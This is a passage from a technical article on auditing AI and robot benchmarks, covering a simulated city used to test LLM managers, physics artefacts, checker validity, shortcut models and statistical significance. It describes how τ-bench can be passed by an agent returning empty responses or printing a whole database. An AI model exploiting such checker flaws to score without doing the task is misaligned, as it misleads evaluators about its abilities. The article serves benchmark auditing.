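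Memphis simulates the first two shifts. GPT-6.1 Sol again plays the manager, and a separate instance of the model plays the workers, shops and technicians, following a file of facts about the city. Prices, stock and other facts that the real workers saw stay the same in every trial. For each seed, software draws the unobserved facts from plausible ranges. A program tracks time and money and randomly introduces worker mistakes at roughly the rates that Ahmed and Khalil counted in the real chats.

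A language model can introduce its own artefacts. In one early trial, it generated an outcome in which the workers couldn't find the delivery address without the internet, so 14 finished lamps never arrived. An early version was also too easy, because an untested lamp made from a light strip inside a card tube worked every time. Ahmed and Khalil responded by specifying more facts in advance and basing the frequency of setbacks on the real attempt.

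### Eighteen rounds of development

In each round of development, Ahmed and Khalil ran the current version twice on each of the same five seeds, once with a page of advice about where to buy parts and who could wire them, and once without it. In most rounds, another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then audited every trial. It read all the messages to and from the simulated city, looked for errors that could have changed the number of lamps delivered, and estimated how many the manager could have delivered without those errors.

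Ahmed and Khalil stopped changing the simulator at the first round that met three conditions:

- No error had probably changed a lamp count.
- Every count was within one lamp of the range that the auditor considered fair.
- The auditor's expected counts differed from the actual ones by at most half a lamp on average, both with and without the advice.

Round 18 was the first to pass. The auditor judged seven of its ten trials fair, two mostly fair and one partly fair. In the partly fair trial, a simulated technician refused three times to take on more work, although he had the capacity according to the facts file. The auditor estimated a 45% chance that these refusals had reduced the number of lamps.

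Stopping at the first successful round makes the simulator look somewhat better than it is, because a version can pass partly by luck. When Ahmed and Khalil ran three more rounds on the same version with Claude Opus 5.5 as the manager, one of the three would have failed the conditions. The auditor also makes mistakes. Ahmed and Khalil checked four audits by hand and fully agreed with 13 of the 19 findings.

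### Simulated and real setbacks

These audits can show only whether the simulated city followed its facts file. To test whether the file was realistic, Ahmed and Khalil compared how often eight kinds of setback occurred in the real chats and in the final simulated round. For six of the eight, the 90% intervals for the real and simulated rates overlap.

This is a weak test because some of the real rates are based on only two to six cases. Technicians missed a promised time in 3 of 5 real cases, which gives an interval from 27% to 85%, so a wide range of simulated rates would overlap with it. Ahmed and Khalil estimate that narrowing this interval to 10 percentage points on either side would take about 65 cases, or 13 real attempts of the same size.

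The clearest mismatch was in car rides. All 44 simulated rides with a quoted time of at least 25 minutes ran late (90% interval about 94% to 100%), compared with 4 of 6 real rides (34% to 87%). Yet the typical simulated ride took 1.57 times as long as quoted, within the real range of 1.5 to 2. A simulator that lengthened every ride by about half would produce realistic delays but no punctual rides. A worker's first request for an item also failed more often in simulation than in reality.

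A simulation can also be wrong when its overall rate is compatible with the real one. In this case, the simulated technicians who wired the lamps kept all 20 of their promised times, and all six missed promises came from a shop that offered to do the wiring and then withdrew, so the delays affected the wrong people. No audit could detect this error, because each technician behaved as the facts file described.

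To estimate the effect, Ahmed and Khalil recalculated the results of the trials with advice as if the simulated technicians were late as often as the real ones. Delays of 30 to 60 minutes would mean only about 0.04 fewer lamps per trial, because the managers had ordered the wiring well in advance. Delays of about two hours on the day of collection would mean between 1.2 and 2.3 fewer lamps.

### What one real attempt can establish

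The real manager had no finished lamps after two shifts. In Memphis, GPT-6.1 Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamps without the advice, with a 95% interval from 0 to 2.6. These results are compatible, but one real attempt is little evidence about an absolute rate. The real manager also had three more shifts, so it had less reason to hurry.

The evidence about kinds of failure is more detailed. In 7 of 15 simulated trials without the advice, GPT-6.1 Sol stopped looking for a scarce part that it could still have bought, as it had in Cairo. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11 of 15. But Ahmed and Khalil acknowledge that they built some of this resemblance into the simulation. They knew how the real attempt had failed, and they made stands scarce because the real workers had found few.

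No one knows whether Memphis ranks models correctly, because only one model managed the real workers. The simulated ranking also depends on the advice. Claude Opus 5.5 delivered more lamps without it (2.2 against 1.0), and GPT-6.1 Sol delivered more with it (9.2 against 4.6). Ahmed and Khalil wrote the advice around GPT-6.1 Sol's mistakes, which may explain why it had opposite effects on the two models. They say they have no evidence that Memphis scores predict performance with real workers.

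They do derive a limit on how wrong a simulated score can be:

|real score − simulated score| ≤ R · Σ εₜ

Both scores are long-run averages, and R is the highest possible score. The error εₜ is the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of any event at step t, averaged over the situations that the agent would reach in reality. If R is 10 lamps and εₜ is 0.001 at each of a trial's 200 steps, the simulated score can be wrong by up to 10 × 200 × 0.001 = 2 lamps. Ahmed and Khalil did not estimate these errors for Memphis, so the formula gives no numerical guarantee there.

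The formula does show why a simulator can be accurate for one agent and misleading for another. Claude Opus 5.5 dealt more often with businesses that the real workers had never contacted, so its score depends more on invented facts. The same applies to physics engines. A false contact in a basket's wall can determine the score of a policy that puts objects near the basket, while having no effect on a policy that never does.

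## How to audit a benchmark before trusting its results

An audit tests whether a benchmark's scores reflect what the policies did. Most of the checks need no retraining, and several need no trained policy. The table starts with the checks that take the least work, because a fault they expose can make the more demanding ones pointless.

| Check | What it can detect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pin versions and settings | Different tests published under one name | Reading configuration files |
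| Run a motionless policy, a random one and the scripted expert | Tasks that need no skill, false alarms, dead sensors, impossible scenes | Three passes without a neural network |
| Repeat identical seeds | Verdicts that change by chance | About ten runs each of 30 scenarios |
| Inspect starting states | Embedded or floating objects, tasks already complete | About a second of simulated time per state |
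| Log every physics step | False contacts, sudden ejections | Two to three minutes of computing per simulated minute in RoboTwin |
| Probe the checker | Incomplete attempts that pass, valid ones that fail | $0.78 and 18 minutes per task with SimAudit |
| Vary thresholds | Rankings that depend on an arbitrary limit | No new episodes if the logs are complete |
| Replay disputed episodes | Whether a fault decided the outcome | One rerun per episode, without the policy |
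| Rerun after a repair | Whether the repair works and what else it changes | A new evaluation of every policy |

### From settings to starting states

Testers should print the value of every setting while the benchmark is running, because one configuration file can override another, which made FGPrompt's sliding setting hard to trace. Benchmarks that depend on live websites are harder to keep unchanged. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section of OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer. This lowered the measured success rate of the leading open-source agent by 28 percentage points. The researchers recommend freezing the environment when the benchmark is released.

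A policy that never moves the robot should not complete any task or hit anything. If it succeeds, the task starts complete or the checker accepts inaction. Any collision the benchmark records is a false alarm, unless something in the scene moved into the robot. In the formula m = s·c + f·(1 − c), this policy's true collision rate c is zero, so its measured rate m equals the false-alarm rate f. A moving robot may have a higher f, because many false contacts arise only when the robot handles an object. If none of 300 motionless episodes triggers the collision rule, the false-alarm rate at rest is below 1% with 95% confidence.

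A random policy tests for the opposite error. Its erratic movements should produce many collisions and large forces, so a safety rule that records none is probably broken. This check would have exposed the contact forces that were always zero in Gym's Ant. The scripted expert shows whether the checker accepts at least one solution for each scene. Testers should count the expert's failures before the benchmark drops those seeds, since the simulator may have caused them.

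Repeating runs with the same seed can help locate the source of variation. If a tester replays the same recorded commands twice and the states differ, the simulator isn't repeatable. If the replay reproduces the episode exactly but the policy's result still changes from run to run, the variation comes from the policy's own random choices or its inputs, such as the rendered images.

To inspect starting states, a tester loads each one and lets the objects settle without running a policy. The software records the deepest overlap, the highest speed and whether the success checker or a safety rule has already fired. Letting LIBERO's 2,000 stored states settle for 0.75 seconds each takes 25 minutes of simulated time.

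Stored states are also only a sample of the possible scenes, and policies may have overfitted to that sample. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, tested this by drawing new states. On LIBERO, new states from the same generator changed the success rates of three policies by less than one percentage point. On CALVIN, where a robot attempts chains of five tasks, the blocks' starting positions vary in training but are fixed in the standard test. When the researchers varied the positions in the test too, the vision-language-action model X-VLA completed an average of 3.14 tasks per chain instead of 4.17.

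### From logs to reruns

In RoboTwin, SimuGuard's logging adds about two to three minutes of computing to each simulated minute. Video can miss events between frames, and Chen and colleagues found that recording it raised the time per RoboTwin episode from 86 to 160 seconds. They instead plotted the paths of the object and gripper against the region the checker accepts, and watched a video only if the plot looked wrong.

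An auditor can probe the checker by staging attempts that the expert never makes. SimAudit does this with language models, but a person can stage the obvious cases by hand: an object still in the gripper, a task half done, a valid placement at an unusual angle, or a stack about to fall. SimAudit covers only success checkers, so safety rules need separate probes, such as an arm that presses hard on an obstacle without moving it or strikes it with a carried object.

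These staged states remain useful after a repair. Song and colleagues kept theirs as regression tests to check whether a later code change brings back an old fault.

Testers can vary most thresholds using the logs alone, and they should also vary the audit's own. Zhou and colleagues scaled the thresholds of SimuGuard's detector by factors between 0.5 and 2 on RoboLab. For π0.5-DROID, the share of flagged episodes ranged from 9.6% to 26.7%, but the success rate after excluding those episodes stayed between 29.0% and 30.6%.

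Testers should keep the recorded actions when they replay a disputed episode. LingBot-VA failed 21 episodes of the can task in which an ejection occurred. Zhou and colleagues reran each one, letting the policy take over one second before the first ejection. With the physics unchanged, 10 of the 21 succeeded, because the policy's random choices often avoided the ejection. With a limit on ejection speed, 15 succeeded. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.18), and without the unchanged runs, testers would have credited the limit with all 15 successes.

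A rerun after a repair should include tasks that the fault did not affect, to check the repair for side effects. LingBot-VA's success rate on 39 such RoboTwin tasks barely changed after the engine repair. If the two sets of 780 episodes were independent, the 95% margin of error on that change would be about 2.7 percentage points, so the result rules out a large side effect but not one of one or two points.

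### When doing nothing counts as success

Zhu and colleagues turned their recommendations into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, for tests in which software agents carry out tasks with tools. It covers reporting and two kinds of validity. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the benchmark records a success if and only if the agent completed the task, which for a success checker means s = 1 and f = 0.

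τ-bench shows what happens when these conditions fail. In its airline section, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings through software tools. In 38% of the tasks, the request is impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The benchmark checks this by testing whether the booking database is unchanged. An agent that returns only empty responses therefore passes all these tasks and scores 38%, while an agent based on the language model GPT-4o scored 35%.

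Zhu and colleagues treat this as a failure of both kinds of validity. An agent can pass by doing nothing, without knowing the ticket rules, so the task doesn't measure that knowledge. The database is also unchanged whether the agent correctly refuses or gives no answer, so checking it can't separate the two. Another 2% of the airline tasks accept any response that contains a certain piece of database text, so an agent can pass them by printing the whole database.

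To correct the GPT-4o agent's score, the benchmark would need to check that the agent told the customer the change was impossible. Subtracting 38 points would not correct the score, because some of the agent's successes may be proper refusals.

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks and found faults in outcome validity in seven, faults in task validity in seven and gaps in reporting in all ten. The checklist is a good starting point for robot benchmarks, but its items don't test a physics engine, so a benchmark could satisfy them even if its simulator throws cans out of baskets.

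### Shortcuts and small gains

A policy can also score well without the ability that readers infer from the score. To test for such shortcuts, Jiang and colleagues trained a deliberately simple model with 90 million parameters, combining an existing image encoder with a small network that outputs actions. The model can't process text and receives the task's number instead of the instruction. The table compares its success rates, in percent, with the best published results.

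| Benchmark | Simple model | Best published |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, Spatial | 99.0 | 99.8 |
| LIBERO, Object | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LIBERO, Goal | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| LIBERO, Long | 92.4 | 98.8 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, clean scenes | 60.4 | 95.8 |
| RoboCasa | 18.8 | 79.2 |
| SIMPLER, WidowX arm | 0.0 | 97.9 |

A high score on the first three LIBERO suites is therefore not evidence either way about whether a policy understands language. As Jiang and colleagues point out, a capable policy would also score highly. They tuned the simple model separately for each suite and report the best of several saved versions, which slightly inflates its scores. SafeLIBERO and SafeVLA-Bench reuse LIBERO tasks, so their success rates may have the same weakness.

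Jiang and colleagues also tested whether published gains are statistically significant. They calculated two limits for each comparison because most papers give only an overall success rate. A gain below the lower limit is not significant under any set of episode results that fits the published scores, while a gain at or above the upper limit is significant under all of them.

Suppose two policies attempt the same 500 episodes, and the older one succeeds in 485 (97%) and the newer one in 490 (98%). If w is the number of episodes that only the newer policy completes and l the number that only the older one completes, the test statistic is approximately

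Z = (w − l) / √(w + l)

At the 5% level, a one-sided test requires Z to be at least 1.645. If the newer policy completes every episode the older one did and five more, Z = 5/√5 = 2.24, and the gain is significant. If the two policies fail on entirely different episodes, 15 are completed only by the newer policy and 10 only by the older one, so Z = 5/√25 = 1, and the gain is not significant. The published scores are consistent with both cases. In this example, the gain could not be significant if the newer policy scored below 97.6%, and would always be significant if it scored 98.6% or more.

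The actual method also accounts for differences between tasks. Under this method, 19.8% of claimed improvements on LIBERO were certain to be significant, compared with 19.7% on SIMPLER, 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. RoboCasa and RoboTwin have fewer published results, so the gaps between successive records tend to be larger. The remaining gains may still be real, since many are inconclusive, like the one above. Publishing the result of every episode would settle most of these cases with very little extra effort.

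### Faults in the audit itself

Audit code can also contain errors. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) documents five kinds of fault in its own audit of five language-model benchmarks. These include TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, which test for social bias. The audit edited test questions and measured how the scores changed. A new format or wording should not change the score, but on most of these benchmarks a change of meaning should.

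| Kind of fault | Example |
|---|---|
| The edit never reaches the scorer | New answer labels changed nothing in the TruthfulQA and BBQ questions the scorer used |
| The software misreads answers | It could interpret only 44% of one model's TruthfulQA answers and marked the rest wrong |
| The scorer departs from the benchmark's method | It treated the stereotyped sentence as correct, so a biased model scored 99% on CrowS-Pairs |
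| The error calculation breaks up pairs | It resampled original and edited questions separately |
| The measure doesn't suit the benchmark | A fair model and a broken test would both score zero on BBQ |

One scoring fault appeared while Li and colleagues were repairing another. Each ToxiGen question is whether a statement is toxic. The new scorer compared the probabilities of two possible first words of the model's answer, but it requested only the 50 most likely words. On most questions, neither word was among those 50, so the scorer gave both a probability of zero and defaulted to the more common answer.

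The audit's main measure was

ratio = change after meaning edits / max(change after format edits, change after wording edits, 0.01)

The scorer gave its default answer whatever the question said, so format and wording edits changed nothing. Meaning edits reversed the correct answer, so the default went from right to wrong or vice versa, and the average change was 0.2. The ratio was therefore 0.2/0.01 = 20, which would suggest that the model responded strongly to meaning and not at all to wording. On TruthfulQA, where the scorer worked, the two models had less impressive ratios of 13.0 and 8.3.

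Li and colleagues found the fault only when they looked at the individual probabilities. They now request the two words directly, have a test that fails on the old code, and withhold the ratio when format and wording edits change the score by less than 0.02. The study covers only two models and the five kinds of fault that Li and colleagues happened to encounter, so it can't show how common such faults are.

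The first fault in the table could easily occur in a simulator audit, since a changed setting may never reach the physics engine. Zhou and colleagues checked for this while investigating a false contact between a tube and a rack in RoboDojo. Disabling the rack's distance field, a stored grid of distances to its surface, gave a bit-for-bit identical result. They then raised the rack by 5 mm and the result changed, which showed that their edits were reaching the engine and that it was not using the distance field for that contact.

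### Estimating real artefacts from a reviewed sample

SimuGuard's detector was far more accurate on the can task than on other benchmarks. Five robotics engineers watched 40 flagged clips from that task without knowing where they came from, and judged the motion physically implausible in 37, a precision of 0.925. They found no implausible motion in 20 other clips, chosen because they were easy to mistake for artefacts. On RoboLab and RoboDojo, only 26% and 30% of the checked flags marked real artefacts.

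Many false flags on RoboLab came from a sliding shelf rack and from fruit that starts inside its plate, and 38 of the 39 checked flags of these two kinds were false. On RoboDojo, discarding flags with an overlap of less than 3 mm would raise precision from 30% to 65% but also discard 29% of the real artefacts. With the same number of flags on RoboLab, the detector still finds 84% of the artefacts, compared with 65% for a simple speed limit.

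The reviewed sample makes it possible to estimate the number of real artefacts. The detector flagged 496 of π0.5-DROID's 2,400 RoboLab episodes (20.7%). At a precision of 26%, about 129 of those flags are real. The reviewers also checked 200 unflagged episodes and found one missed artefact, a rate of 0.5%. The estimate is

496 × 0.26 + 1,904 × 0.005 = 129 + 9.5 ≈ 138

or 5.8% of all episodes. The 95% interval for one case in 200 runs from about 0.01% to 2.75%, so the number of missed artefacts could be anywhere from almost none to 52.

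The samples don't quite fit this calculation. The 26% precision pools π0.5-DROID with GR00T N1.7-DROID, and the 200 unflagged episodes pool RoboLab with RoboDojo. For π0.5-DROID on RoboLab alone, precision was 20.2%, and the one miss came from only 50 unflagged episodes. The next table gives both estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Samples used | Real among flagged | Missed among unflagged | Total |
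|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 129 (about 90 to 180) | 9.5 (0 to 52) | 138 |
| π0.5-DROID on RoboLab only | 100 (71 to 173) | 38 (up to 196) | 138 |

The matching totals are a coincidence, and the second row is much less certain. Adding its upper limits gives 369 artefacts, or 15% of episodes, though both counts are unlikely to be that high at once. Watching another 200 of π0.5-DROID's unflagged episodes without finding a miss would lower the upper limit for missed artefacts from 196 to about 42.

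The sampling method matters too. The reviewers selected flagged episodes by type and weighted the results by how common each type was. For unflagged episodes on RoboLab, they picked 50 tasks at random for each policy and took one episode from each, so a task with few unflagged episodes counted as much as one with many. One of the paper's authors watched all 400 RoboLab and RoboDojo episodes and answered a different question depending on whether the detector had flagged the episode. This is weaker evidence than the blind review on the can task. The single miss was an object stuck to the gripper, which the detector wasn't built to find.

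### Repairing, excluding or reporting bounds

Reporting bounds on the success rate is the safest response to a known artefact, and sometimes the bounds are enough to rank two policies. If missed artefacts on RoboLab were as common as the reviewed sample allows, π0.5-DROID's success rate would lie between 24.9% and 37.2%, and GR00T's between 8.1% and 18.4%. These ranges don't overlap, so π0.5-DROID ranks higher whatever the outcomes of the affected episodes would have been. On RoboTwin's container tasks, the bounds for LingBot-VA and HyVLA overlap, so they don't establish which policy ranks higher.

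The width of the bounds depends on how accurately the detector flags artefacts. Treating every flag as a real artefact would give π0.5-DROID bounds of 23.8% and 44.4%. Reviewing samples of flagged and unflagged episodes narrows these to 26.8% and 32.6%, even with the estimated number of missed artefacts included.

Excluding the affected episodes gives a single score and needs no new runs. But it assumes that those episodes are as difficult as the rest, and it makes the score depend on the detector used to find them. Two laboratories with different detectors would publish different results for the same episodes.

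Repairing the fault is the best choice when artefacts are frequent, because developers can then measure the policy without it. Repair matters even more for collision rates than for success rates, because most of the collisions recorded for a very safe robot are false alarms. Developers can apply a repaired checker to recorded episodes if the recordings contain the necessary states, but they need to run new episodes after repairing a physics engine.

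Repairs also make new scores incomparable with published ones. LingBot-VA scored 89% on the container tasks in the released engine and 98% in the repaired one. A new policy that scored 95% in the repaired engine would seem better than LingBot-VA if compared with the published 89%, even though LingBot-VA scores higher under the same conditions. No single correction can convert the old scores, because the five models Zhou and colleagues tested gained between 4 and 13 points.

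Developers should give a repaired benchmark a new version number, keep the old version available and run several well-known policies on both. Researchers who compare scores across versions should rerun the older policies or leave them out.

### What a paper should report

Some papers already assess their own benchmarks. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests agents on scientific machine-learning tasks, checks its benchmark against the three parts of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and identifies the lack of results from human researchers as the main gap. Li and colleagues ask auditors to publish a history of the faults they find, including how each fault appeared in the reported numbers and whether it arose during a repair.

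For a simulated safety benchmark, a paper should report:

- the versions of the benchmark, simulator and physics engine, and every setting that affects motion or contact;
- the exact rules for success and collision, with results at more than one threshold;
- success, collision and safe-success rates for the policy, a motionless policy, a random policy and the scripted expert;
- the seed, starting state and verdict of every episode, including seeds the benchmark skipped;
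- how often verdicts changed when the same episodes were repeated;
- the number of suspected artefacts, how many a person checked, how the sample was drawn, and the bounds on the score;
- every repair, with scores before and after it on affected and unaffected tasks, and any known fault that remains.
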